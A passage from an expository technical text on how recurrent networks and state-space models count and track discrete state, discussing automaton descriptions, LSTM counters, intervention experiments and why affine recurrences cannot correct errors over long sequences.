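Every network has a discrete description because of how its numbers are stored, but the size of that description after minimisation depends on the network. Minimisation reduces the one-bit unit from up to 2^32 bit patterns to two functional states, which is a discovery about the unit. Other networks may not shrink as far. Bergsträßer and colleagues study this as succinctness, the size of the smallest description of a language in a given format. They focus on the transformer, a network that looks back over the whole string instead of carrying a hidden state forward. They prove that for some languages the smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger than a transformer that recognises them, so an automaton can exist and still be far too large to write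 down. Even deciding whether a given transformer accepts any string at all can require memory exponential in the transformer's size.

A description should also correctly predict how a network behaves at untested lengths, which the 100-state automaton for the counting network can't do. Weiss and colleagues describe the LSTM as a counter machine, even though they assume finite precision throughout. Strictly speaking, their LSTM is also a finite automaton, because a 32-bit floating-point number that goes up by 1 at each step stops increasing at 2^24, or about 16.8 million. But the LSTM they trained on a^n b^n began to fail after n = 256, far below that limit, so the number format did not cause the failure and counting bit patterns would not have predicted it.

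### The states that survive noise

Noise is a better argument for describing a network as a finite automaton than the number of bit patterns. If small disturbances erase most differences between hidden states, the differences that remain may be the part of the computation worth reporting. For two units, noise of 0.01 reduces 2^64 possible states to at most about 2,500 distinguishable ones, and a network that has learned a simple task may use only a few of them.

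The networks that Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained with noise are of this kind. Each had 20 units. In the one they describe for the third Tomita grammar, only four units stayed active, and the hidden states formed eight tight clusters. Minimisation reduced these to five states, the fewest possible for the task. In a network that learned to add numbers in base 4, only one unit fed back into the hidden layer. It presumably stored the carry, the only information that has to pass from one digit to the next.

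Predictions based on the clusters also held for long strings. The training strings had at most 100 symbols, but 20 networks trained on the Tomita task all stayed perfectly accurate on strings of a million symbols, while an ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000. The networks did equally well on strings that begin with b and end with a, which required them to remember the first symbol throughout. Five states explain these results much better than 2^640 bit patterns do.

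However, the theorem of Maass and Orponen doesn't imply that such clusters exist. The states of its automaton are groups of probability distributions over hidden states, and these distributions can overlap, so the same hidden state can occur after a string that the network should accept and after one that it should reject. In that case, no partition of the hidden states will recover the automaton. Separate regions are guaranteed only if the noise is bounded and the network is perfectly reliable.

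The theorem also requires a gap between the probabilities of accepting and rejecting. A sentiment classifier with a little noise has no such gap, because some reviews end up so close to the middle of the line that the classifier is almost equally likely to call them positive or negative. Noise still limits how finely the network can distinguish positions on the line, but it doesn't create natural boundaries between them.

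Changing the precision can show whether the states belong to the network or to the number format. A parity network with two stable states has two functional states at both 32 and 64 bits. In the counting network, going from 32 to 64 bits more than doubles the longest distinguishable count, so an automaton extracted at one precision would be the wrong size at the other.

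## Counting in larger recurrent networks

In the two-unit network, the states for successive counts get closer together as the count rises, until the network can no longer distinguish them. An LSTM can avoid this and, in principle, count exactly, because each of its units stores a number that no squashing function limits. Trained LSTMs count less reliably, and finding the count in a network's hidden state is not enough to show that the network uses it.

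### How an LSTM adds and subtracts

Each LSTM unit has two values, a cell c and an output h. Only h is visible to the other units and to the readout. The two values change as follows:

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

h(t) = o · tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change g lies between −1 and 1. The network recomputes all four at every step from the new symbol and the previous outputs.

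Weiss and colleagues give the settings that turn a cell into a counter. With f and i both at 1, a g of 1 adds 1 to the cell and a g of −1 subtracts 1. Setting i to 0 and f to 1 leaves the count unchanged, and setting both to 0 resets it to zero. These values are all at the ends of their ranges, where the gates saturate, so a network can reach and hold them fairly easily. As long as o is above zero, h is zero only when the count is zero, so the readout can use h to test for a zero count.

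A cell with f = 1 is a line attractor, like the one in the sentiment classifiers. But every symbol moves the state by exactly one unit, so the counts stay on whole numbers, one unit apart, however high they go.

A GRU has no separate cell. Its update is

h(t) = z · h(t−1) + (1 − z) · g

with z between 0 and 1 and g between −1 and 1. The new value is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range, and high counts have to crowd together. A GRU could record the a's by halving its state at each one, but no value of z will double the state again for the b's. With z at 0 the GRU turns into a simple tanh network, so it could still count by winding and unwinding as the two-unit network does, with the same loss of precision.

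Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU with ten units each on a^n b^n, up to n = 100. When the LSTM began to fail after n = 256, it rejected a^n b^n and accepted the string with one extra b. The GRU began accepting strings with one extra b at n = 39, well inside its training range.

Unequal steps are one imperfection that could make the LSTM's count drift. If each a adds 0.99 and each b removes 0.98, as in an example from Weiss and colleagues, then a^n b^n leaves 0.01n in the cell. If the readout accepts any cell value within half a unit of zero, the first error comes at about n = 50, and a network that counts correctly up to n = 256 must have steps that match to within about 0.002.

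The other possibility is a leak, with f slightly below 1. Each a stays in the cell about n steps longer than the matching b, so the leak leaves the final count too low by roughly n²(1 − f). With a forget gate of 0.999, the error reaches half a unit at n = 23. To keep the error below half a unit up to n = 256, f would have to be within about eight millionths of 1.

A leak brings the count to zero too early, so the network would accept strings with too few b's. The trained LSTM accepted strings with too many b's, which suggests that its steps up and down were unequal. The counter machine describes this network accurately for only a few hundred symbols.

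### Whether learned counters last

In a^n b^n the count rises once and falls once. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden units on balanced brackets, where the number of open brackets can rise and fall any number of times. The training set had 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. After every symbol, the network had to predict all the symbols that could come next. An opening bracket is always possible, and a closing bracket is possible only if some bracket is still open. A string counted as correct only if all these predictions were right.

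On 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the LSTM made no mistakes in nine of ten trials and got one string wrong in the tenth. The median GRU got 84 per cent of the strings right, and the median simple network 7 per cent. Even an LSTM with a single unit learned the task. Suzgun and colleagues also interleaved six kinds of bracket, which requires six counters. In one LSTM with eight units, they found six cells that each tracked the depth of one kind in even steps. But when two kinds of bracket had to nest properly, which requires a stack, no network got even 2 per cent of the longer strings right.

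Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, came to a much gloomier view, that the counters LSTMs learn are prone to collapse. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500, with ten starting points per setting. Their networks gave one verdict at the end of each string, so the data had to include strings from outside the language, and the results depended heavily on which ones. For a^n b^n c^n the average accuracies were as follows, where guessing scores 50 per cent:

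| Strings outside the language | Trained LSTM | LSTM with random, frozen weights | Trained second-order network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Valid strings with up to a quarter of the symbols edited | 90.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% |
| Near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many | 74.4% | 74.5% | 82.1% |

In the frozen LSTM, only the final classifier learned anything. On near misses it did as well as a fully trained LSTM.

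Dave and colleagues attribute the failure to the step from the cell to the output. If the steps up and down don't cancel, the remainder in the cell grows with n, and tanh flattens it. With a remainder of 5 and the output gate fully open, the output is 0.99991, and one more unit changes it by only 0.00008. A classifier that can't resolve this difference gives strings with these two remainders the same label. Saturated outputs keep the gates steady and therefore the count consistent, but they make the count harder for the classifier to read. In an LSTM whose states they plot, the gates also wipe out the count when a closing bracket comes, after the cell has moved steadily through the opening brackets. Random negatives hide these problems because a classifier can reject most of them without counting.

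Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in training. Suzgun and colleagues corrected their networks after every symbol, so a string of 50 symbols supplied 50 targets. Dave and colleagues supplied one label per string and used a different optimiser. Both groups worked on plain balanced brackets. Dave and colleagues' two-unit LSTMs averaged 83 per cent on edited strings, while Suzgun and colleagues needed only one unit. An LSTM can therefore represent the counter, but Dave and colleagues' training did not produce it.

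The complaint about easy negatives has less force against Suzgun and colleagues. Their test contained only valid strings, but to predict every next symbol, a network must tell a depth of zero from a depth of one, which is the distinction that near misses test. Some LSTMs can also handle near misses. Weiss and colleagues took values of n up to 200, changed the number of a's and the number of b's by at most two each, and found that their LSTM classified all 1,000 test strings correctly. However, they had trained that network until it made no errors on a separate set of strings, whereas the table averages good and bad runs.

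The word "collapse" is also questionable. A drifting counter gets worse as strings get longer, but Dave and colleagues report that accuracy held steady from 41 symbols to 500. Their counters must either have failed on strings shorter than any in the test or never have formed. They also describe the second-order network as lacking any mechanism for counting, yet it matched the LSTM on random strings and beat it on near misses, so accuracy on this test is poor evidence about whether a network counts.

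Suzgun and colleagues claim too much in the other direction when they call the counting unbounded. Their longest strings had 100 symbols, and the LSTM that failed after n = 256 would have looked perfect at that length.

### Moving a count from one run to another

A cell's activity may track the count without affecting the network's output. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by copying counts from one run into another. Their networks read 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger symbol, then had to produce the same number of responses and stop.

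The simplest program for this task has two variables. A count goes up with each item and down with each response, and a phase records whether the trigger has arrived. If a network works this way, we should be able to copy the count from one run into another. Suppose one run has read three items, while a second has read one item and the trigger and produced one response. The second run has a count of 0 and is about to stop. If we replace its count with the first run's count of 3, it should produce three more responses before stopping.

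Since the count may be spread over many units, Grant and colleagues rotate the hidden state into new coordinates, copy a block of these coordinates from one run to the other, and rotate back. They fit the rotation on 10,000 swaps and test it on new ones, counting a swap as successful only if the entire continuation is right. Copying units directly, without the rotation, works much worse. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, but copying both gave the predicted behaviour in only 40 per cent of swaps.

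They also tried a rival program, which keeps separate counts of items and responses and stops when the two are equal. And they repeated everything with a more flexible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. These are the success rates for the single count and for the rival program's count of items, in networks with 128 units:

| Network and task | Single count, rotation | Item count, rotation | Single count, linear map | Item count, linear map |
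|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, items and responses differ | 94.6% | 48.1% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| LSTM, items and responses differ | 99.3% | 54.2% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| GRU, same symbol for both | 37.0% | 25.0% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| LSTM, same symbol for both | 95.8% | 86.0% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

When items and responses are different symbols, the rotation clearly favours the single count. The linear map hardly discriminates between the programs, because the single count equals the item count minus the response count, and a map that can mix coordinates can build the single count from the other two. The linear map can't fit every program, though. With a third program, which travels a fixed distance in steps of adjustable size, it reached only 72 and 89 per cent for the GRUs on the two tasks.

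The state of the GRU in the third row moves along a line while the network reads items. At the trigger, it jumps to the start of a parallel line and moves in the same direction again, at a speed that depends on the number of items. The network is neither counting down nor keeping two counts. The linear map can still control it with 99 per cent success as though it had a single count, but Grant and colleagues do not conclude that it has one. If the map is flexible enough, controlling a network through a variable is weaker evidence than it seems that the network has that variable.

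Even where the single count fits well, it doesn't behave quite like a symbol. In a program, replacing 3 with 17 is no harder than replacing 3 with 4. In the GRU, these replacements failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, and the failure rate changed fairly smoothly. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. Grant and colleagues call such variables graded, or symbol-like. They suggest practice may be part of the cause, since a network that counts to 20 also passes through all the smaller numbers, and the data used to fit the rotation also contained more small counts.

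Because no number in the task exceeded 20, a finite automaton with one state for each combination of phase and count would predict the same swap results as an unlimited counter. The experiment gives good evidence that the network stores the count in a form that later steps use, but no evidence about how high it can count.

A network can also solve the task without storing a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one position in two-layer transformers with a state from a different sequence, and the output stayed the same in 96 per cent of cases. These transformers recompute the answer from the whole input at every step.

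### Stopping after the right number of copies

*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) also examines counting down to a stop. The networks read eight symbols, drawn from sixteen kinds, and then an instruction to repeat them two, three or four times. They must then output the copies and an end marker without further input, so the hidden state alone must determine when to stop.

Dräger trained five tanh networks and five linear state-space models, all with 128 hidden units. On new sequences, all ten stopped at the right step. To isolate the effect of the instruction, Dräger ran each network twice on the same eight symbols with different instructions, and followed the difference Δ between the two hidden states. In a tanh network with recurrent weights W,

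Δ(t+1) = D(t+1) · W · Δ(t)

D is a diagonal matrix with one entry per unit. Each entry is the average slope of tanh between that unit's total inputs in the two runs. The equation is exact, and D carries all the effects of the nonlinearity. Without D, the difference never predicted the right continuation. With D's entries shuffled among the units, it did so 1 per cent of the time. With D replaced at each step by its average over other sequences, it still did so 86 per cent of the time. The timing therefore depends on which units tanh damps at which step, and only slightly on the symbols that the network is copying.

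A network that has finished two of four copies has two left, as does one that has finished one of three. If the symbols are the same, the two hidden states belong to the same functional state, and in the tanh networks they also lay close together. On average, the distance between them was about a sixth of the distance between states with one copy more or less to go. The ratio varied, however, and was 0.86 for one combination of count and position.

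Dräger then tried to remove a copy. From one group of sequences, Dräger estimated how the hidden state at the start of a copy changes when one fewer copy remains, and expressed the result as a formula:

T(h) = h + d + M(h − m)

Here m is the average state, d is the average change, and the matrix M adjusts the change to the particular state. Dräger applied T once to the hidden state for a new sequence and then let the unmodified network continue. The network stopped exactly one copy early in 99.5 per cent of cases, and in 94.4 per cent the entire output was also correct.

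Adding only the average change for the same instruction and the same copy gave a correct output in 73 per cent of cases, so most, but not all, of the change is common to all sequences. When Dräger fitted T with the target states shuffled among the sequences, no output was completely correct. The number of copies left can therefore be edited, but T acts on the whole hidden state and doesn't isolate that number from the stored symbols.

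The edit also doesn't show whether the network is counting copies or steps. Every sequence has eight symbols, so one copy fewer always means eight steps fewer. "Two copies left, at the third symbol" and "fourteen steps left" describe the same states, and both predict every result of the experiment. Dräger points out that varying the length of the sequence would distinguish the two descriptions.

Training does not always produce this arrangement. Dräger trained five more tanh networks on one to six copies, and four learned the task. Two of those four had the same arrangement and responded to the same edit. In the other two, the hidden state at high counts still depended substantially on the original instruction, even when the remaining work was identical.

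### Stopping by phase

The linear models use a quite different method to stop at the right time. Their update multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, which divides the 128 dimensions into 64 planes. At each step, the state in each plane turns through a fixed angle and changes in length by a fixed factor. The difference between two instructions turns in the same way, and each plane adds a contribution to the end marker's score.

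A model with three planes shows how this can time a stop without any quantity that goes down by one with each copy. Suppose the planes turn by 40, 70 and 110 degrees per step, and ignore the changes in length. The instruction sets the starting angles so that all three point in the same direction at the stopping step. Their contributions, the cosines of the angles, then sum to 3. One step earlier they sum to only 0.77, and two steps earlier to −1.36. A different instruction sets different starting angles, so the planes line up at a different step.

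Dräger found this pattern in all five linear models, with contributions that largely cancelled during copying and reinforced one another at the end. To test whether the timing depended on this pattern, Dräger turned the difference in each plane by a separate random angle, leaving all the lengths unchanged. The models still copied nearly every symbol correctly but stopped on time in only 1.5 to 4.7 per cent of runs. When Dräger turned the differences in all the planes by the same angle, which preserves their relative phases, the models stopped on time in 27 to 32 per cent of runs. The relative phases are therefore necessary for correct timing, but the direction of the whole pattern relative to the readout also matters.

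Yet the number of copies is easy to adjust by changing the hidden state directly. For each model, Dräger found one direction in the space of hidden states along which a step forward or back adds or removes a copy. When a model had been instructed to make three copies, moving its hidden state along this direction produced one, two, four or five copies instead, with completely correct output in 91 to 97 per cent of runs. No model had trained on five copies, and Dräger had not used four when fitting the direction. The method failed at six copies.

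"Copies left" is thus a good summary of both kinds of network within the range tested, and an experimenter can change it in both. But we need the dynamics, not just this count, to predict that rotating 64 planes independently ruins the stopping and leaves the copying intact.

### An attractor explanation that failed

Explanations in terms of dynamics can also be wrong. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) studied text-to-speech systems that lose count when a sentence repeats a word, as in "The dog was very very very big". They compared each repetitive sentence with one of the same length in which different words replaced the repeats. With six or more repeats, six systems produced exactly the right number in 18.2 per cent of cases, compared with 94.3 per cent for the comparison sentences.

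An attractor offers a neat explanation. If each repeat has nearly the same effect on the system's internal state, the state may approach a fixed point and high counts may become indistinguishable, as in the two-unit network. For this to happen, each repeat should multiply every difference between states by at most some factor q below 1. This idea motivated the study. (The systems don't carry a single hidden vector, so the state in question covers a window of activity.)

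Borodin and colleagues measured q in five of the six systems as the largest factor by which one repeat can stretch a small difference. The values ranged from 21 to 348, and q was above 1 for every sentence, repetitive or not. The system with a typical counting error of zero had a q of about 25, near the bottom of the range. Two earlier methods had given misleading results. One gave values close to 1 but wrongly assumed that attention moves steadily through the text. The other gave values below 1 because it measured the typical spread of states rather than the greatest stretching.

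The explanation needed contraction in every direction, and the result rules that out. The direction that holds the count could still contract, as one direction does at a saddle. A large q does not indicate chaos either, because stretching over one step is weak evidence about long-run behavior. For example, the update that sends (u, v) to (0.5u + 100v, 0.5v) turns a difference of 0.01 in v into a difference of 1 in u, so its q is about 100, yet every state converges to zero.

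Borodin and colleagues could estimate the requested number of repeats from the systems' late internal states even while the speech was wrong, so they argue that the systems still contained the count. For 2 to 32 repeats, the estimate was typically off by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.8, which is accurate enough to distinguish 8 from 32 but not 11 from 12. It was worse for 48 to 128 repeats. In that range, it was no better than a constant guess in two of the five systems, and in two others the length of the audio predicted the number at least as well. The internal states therefore keep an approximate record of the count, but they may never have contained an exact count.

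The errors also depend on which words are used, which is odd if the system counts by adding one for each word. With the number of words fixed, four of the systems were exactly right 10 per cent of the time when one word repeated, 48 per cent when two alternated, 74 per cent with a cycle of four and 93 per cent with a cycle of eight. Perhaps distinct words let a system keep its place in the text without counting. VITS, which assigns a duration to each piece of the input and so doesn't need to count, did no worse on repetitive sentences than on others.

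Testing whether the systems lose the exact count or fail to use it requires changing their internal state and observing the effect on their speech. Borodin and colleagues tried this, but their edits failed even in a check where they should have worked, so the cause of the miscounting is still unknown.

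## Why linear recurrent models lose track on long sequences

Counting is one case of state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of a discrete state that changes with each input. Parity is the simplest case, with only two states. Following three objects as they change places is harder. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in code. The variables x, y and z start at 0, 1 and 2. The program swaps x with y, which gives 1, 0, 2, then y with z, which gives 1, 2, 0, and then x with y again, which gives 2, 1, 0.

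Three objects have six possible orders, so an automaton with six states tracks them exactly. The order of the inputs matters, unlike in parity. Swapping x with y and then y with z turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 0, but the same swaps in reverse order give 2, 0, 1.

A tanh network can learn this task from sequences of at most 60 inputs and still be accurate at 1,000. Many newer recurrent models, designed to compete with transformers, fail on sequences slightly longer than 60 or never learn the task. Much of this weakness comes from their linear recurrence, which also makes them fast to train.

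### Affine updates and parallel training

State-space models such as Mamba use an affine recurrence:

h(t) = A(x(t)) · h(t−1) + b(x(t))

The matrix A and the vector b may depend on the input but not on the hidden state. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so the update multiplies each component of the hidden state by a number and then adds b. Linear-attention models such as DeltaNet keep a matrix as their hidden state, but their update is affine too.

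Two affine steps in a row make another affine step:

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = A₂A₁h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then combine the results, and so on. Eight steps take three rounds, and a million take about 20. Two tanh steps don't simplify in this way, so the obvious method is to compute them one after another.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineering can't remove this difference entirely. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that probably require about (log n)² rounds of parallel computation for n inputs, while affine networks never need much more than log n. For 64,000 to a million inputs, that means 256 to 400 rounds instead of 16 to 20. The (log n)² estimate depends on unproved conjectures about computational complexity.

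### What affine models can represent

A network can track parity with a single number that starts at 1. It multiplies the number by −1 for each 1 in the input and by 1 for each 0. Standard Mamba can't do this because its multipliers lie between 0 and 1, but a variant called Negative Mamba allows multipliers down to −1.

A single layer with a diagonal A is not enough to track the three objects. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, at finite precision, one such layer can track a system of reversible moves only if the order of the moves makes no difference. Two layers can track the objects. The first keeps the parity of the swaps, and the second turns a point on a circle by multiples of 120 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the first layer. The two parities and three positions on the circle combine to give the six possible orders of the objects.

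Training rarely finds this solution. Shakerinava and colleagues trained several diagonal models, with one or two layers, on sequences of up to 60 inputs, and none of them tracked the three objects at length 100. An ordinary nonlinear network tracked them up to length 1,000. When the researchers started training close to the hand-built solution, a two-layer model learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

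*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) attributed such failures to limits on what the models can represent. It argues that Mamba and its relatives can't track permutations of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. The argument doesn't cover permutations of three objects, which a two-layer model can represent.

### Why an affine update cannot correct errors

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, ask what happens to small errors in the hidden state. Their central theorem has a short proof. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every symbolic state as it was, such as two ones in parity or the same swap twice. Since affine steps combine into affine steps, the whole sequence changes the hidden state by

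F(h) = Ah + b

Let c₁ and c₂ be the hidden states that represent two different symbols. An exact tracker must return each of them to itself, so F(c₁) = c₁ and F(c₂) = c₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂

So A leaves the difference between any two representations unchanged, and it does the same to any combination of such differences. Now suppose the hidden state is off by an error e along one of these directions. Then

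F(c₁ + e) = c₁ + Ae = c₁ + e

and the error is still there in full. These are the directions in which an error does damage, because they lead from one symbol towards another.

An affine map that fixes two points fixes every point on the straight line through them, so unlike the one-bit unit, it can't have two separate stable fixed points. In these terms, the theorem means that an affine tracker has to keep its discrete symbols on a continuous line or plane of fixed points, which has the same weakness as the line attractors in the sentiment classifiers.

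Shrinking the hidden state a little at each step doesn't help. Suppose the two representations are 2 apart, the error is 0.1, and each step multiplies the hidden state by an extra factor of 0.99. After 100 steps the error is down to 0.037, but the representations are only 0.73 apart, so the error is still 5% of the distance between them.

Any smooth update of a single hidden unit that returns two points to themselves must have an average slope of 1 between them. An affine update has the same slope everywhere, so its slope is 1 at both points and small errors there don't shrink. The update h → tanh(2h) also returns two points to themselves, at about −0.958 and 0.958, but its slope is 2 midway between them and only 0.17 at the points themselves. Small errors near either point therefore shrink, as in the one-bit unit.

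A state-dependent recurrence makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. Chung and colleagues also tried a tanh network whose recurrent matrix had a rank of only 2, and the one-layer version never learned to count modulo 6.

The theorem extends to networks that use several hidden states for one symbol, as long as the average hidden state differs between symbols. It doesn't cover a network that represents one symbol by 1 or −1 and another by 3 or −3, because both averages would be 0.

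### How long an affine tracker lasts

An affine network can track correctly for a while without correcting anything. Training leaves it slightly inexact, so each step adds a small error. If η(j) is the part of the error from step j that lies along the separating directions, then the total after t steps is

e(t) = e(0) + η(0) + η(1) + … + η(t−1)

If these errors have an average drift of size d, the total grows to about t · d.

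To decide when this becomes fatal, Chung and colleagues compare two distances, both measured after the readout. The spread R is the average distance between a hidden state and the mean of all hidden states with the same symbol. The separation M is the smallest distance between the means of two symbols. While R/M is below 1/2, a state at the average distance is still closer to its own symbol's mean than to any other. With a threshold τ of 1/2, the horizon is therefore about

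T ≈ τM/d

With a separation of 1 and a drift of 0.002 per step, tracking lasts for 0.5/0.002 = 250 steps. Halving the drift doubles this to 500 steps.

The estimate assumes that the errors all have the same sign. If their signs were random, errors of 0.002 would partly cancel, and the total would take about 62,500 steps to reach 0.5.

More symbols generally shorten the horizon because they must fit in the same space. If k symbols are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the largest safe error is the sine of 180/k degrees. This is 1 for parity, 0.5 for counting modulo 6 and 0.05 for counting modulo 60.

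### Tests on thirteen kinds of network

Chung and colleagues trained eleven affine models and two state-dependent ones on parity, counting modulo 6 and the permutations of three objects. The training sequences increased in length from 2 to 60. They then tested each network at lengths from 100 to 1,000, with 2,000 new sequences per length, and recorded the greatest length at which it was at least 90 per cent accurate. The table gives the best result from 81 training runs for each model, task and number of layers. "Fail" means the network never mastered the training lengths, and 60 means it mastered them but did not reach 90 per cent accuracy at length 100.

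| Model | Update | Parity (1 / 2 layers) | Modulo 6 (1 / 2 layers) | Three objects (1 / 2 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | fail / 60 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | fail / 60 |
| AUSSM (pure rotations) | affine | 1,000 / fail | 200 / 100 | fail / fail |
| Simple AUSSM | affine | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
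| Linear network | affine | fail / 100 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
| Token-gated network | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet-2 and KDA (same results) | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | fail / 100 | fail / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| tanh network | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
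| State-gated network | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The most informative comparison is between the two gated networks, which both multiply the hidden state by a full matrix and then by a gate. In the token-gated network the gate depends only on the current input, while in the state-gated network it also depends on the hidden state.

Chung and colleagues tested whether the networks correct errors by adding a little random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and comparing the run with an undisturbed one on the same inputs. For the three-object task with one layer, the difference between the two runs fell to about five millionths of its original size in the tanh network. In Negative Mamba, 47 per cent of the difference remained after 100 steps, and the decline came from a general shrinking of the hidden state. In the token-gated network, the difference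 had grown by a factor of about 400 billion by step 500.

The network still passes at length 500 despite this growth because its separation grows along with its errors. The ratio between them, which determines whether the symbols are readable, therefore changes much more slowly. But at about 6 per cent growth per step, 32-bit numbers would overflow after some 1,600 steps.

In the affine networks Mamba and Mamba-3, the ratio R/M was above 1/2 from the start. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated network, which are also affine, it started low and climbed past 1/2 before accuracy failed. At first, most of the spread in these two networks lay along directions that don't separate symbols, but near the point of failure more of it lay along directions that do. In the two state-dependent networks, the ratio stayed below 1/2 for all 1,500 steps.

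Across 107 training runs on the three-object task, the step at which the ratio crossed 1/2 correlated at 0.87 with the length at which the network failed, with both on a logarithmic scale. The ratio usually crossed 1/2 before the network failed. At the longest length a network passed, the ratio was typically about 0.97, so the trained readouts worked with nearly twice the spread that the threshold allows. The correlation was about the same for thresholds from 1/2 to 4, but it fell to 0.32 for a threshold of 1/4.

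This method doesn't forecast the failure from the weights, because an analyst has to find the crossing by running the network beyond its training length on sequences with known answers. Chung and colleagues also note that nobody can read the drift d in their formula off a trained model, so they test only its observable consequences. A stronger test would predict the failure from how fast the ratio climbs within the first 60 steps.

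Even so, the ratio contains information that a symbolic description lacks. At length 60, the same six-state table describes the one-layer tanh network, the token-gated network and Gated DeltaProduct. The tanh network still follows the table at 1,000 symbols, but the token-gated network stops passing after 500 and Gated DeltaProduct after 400. For an affine tracker, the table is correct only up to a certain length, and predicting that length requires the drift and separation of the hidden states.

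### Which nonlinear updates help

Nonlinearity alone is not enough to keep track on long sequences. Chung and colleagues changed only the function that a one-layer network applies at each step. On the three-object task, the network reached length 1,000 with tanh, ReLU, taking a maximum, taking a minimum and sorting pairs of units. It failed with LayerNorm, which standardises the values across all units, and with a normalisation that rescales the hidden state to unit length.

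Chung and colleagues suggest that normalisation rescales the whole vector by one factor, so it can't shrink an error without also shrinking the differences between symbols. Tanh and ReLU can damp some units and not others, depending on the hidden state. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, and they tested the normalised networks with only one group of settings and three random seeds.

Some networks with nonlinear updates can still be trained in parallel. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computer can find all the hidden states of a nonlinear network in about (log T)² time for T steps if the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative. Disturbances die out in such a network, as they did in the tanh tracker, which makes it both robust and easier to run in parallel. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes versions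 of the GRU and LSTM that train in parallel. Both solved parity perfectly with one layer, while Mamba-2 failed.

### Parity, lucky seeds and larger tasks

Several affine networks track parity up to length 1,000, but parity is a weak test of error correction. If a network represents the two parities as 1 and −1 and its hidden state is at 1.1, each 1 in the input flips the state between 1.1 and −1.1. The error never shrinks, but the sign stays correct. The network gives a wrong answer only if accumulated errors carry the state across zero.

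The token-gated network is a more serious exception, since with two layers it reached 1,000 on the three-object task. This was its best run, however. Over three random seeds at the same settings its average was 467, with a standard deviation of 462. The state-dependent networks reached 1,000 with every seed on all three tasks, so reporting the best run makes the affine models look closer to them than they are. (One figure must be wrong. Simple AUSSM has an average of 500 on one-layer parity, which is higher than the 300 listed as its best.)

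None of these tasks has more than six states. Chung and colleagues found the same divide on two larger tasks, with eight and twelve states. The state-dependent networks may also have limits. In experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues, the nonlinear network failed to learn counting modulo 60, and no model learned the 60 even permutations of five objects.

An affine model can learn a task of that size under other conditions. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained DeltaNet models with 280 million parameters to predict the text of program traces that shuffle five variables. They allowed the update's eigenvalues to range from −1 to 1. The training programs had up to 64 commands, and the models from all five training runs worked on longer programs. In one model, they traced the ability to a single head, one of several memories that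 work side by side in each layer. Restricting that head's eigenvalues to between 0 and 1 greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows long horizons. The traces also contained print statements that showed the value of some variables, and these may have helped. The theorem requires a sequence of inputs that returns every symbolic state to itself, but a print statement is possible only in some states. The model can use the value in the print statement to correct part of its memory.

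Siems and colleagues expect affine models to perform poorly when the program's steps are uncertain, for example when a swap happens at random. The model has to store a probability for each state, rule out the states that contradict a print statement and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling means dividing by a number that depends on the hidden state, which an affine update can't do. Without rescaling, the stored total in one example halves every round, so a 32-bit number would reach zero after about 150 rounds.

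### Language models beyond their training length

Predicting ordinary text tolerates more error than tracking permutations, but affine language models can also fail on long sequences. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found that the predictions of Mamba models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) became much worse past that length.

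Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that the models reach hidden states that never occurred in training. Every training passage starts from a hidden state of zero and stops after 2,048 tokens, so the model learns to work only with the hidden states that occur within that length. In a small Mamba-2 model, the values in the hidden state were spread almost twice as widely at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. The models that failed also relied too heavily on the opening tokens. Removing those tokens from a long passage changed the later predictions a great deal, although tokens that far back should have had little effect.

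If this explanation is right, training from other starting states should repair the models without any long passages. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four kinds of starting state on Mamba-2 models with 370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters, for only 100 further training steps:

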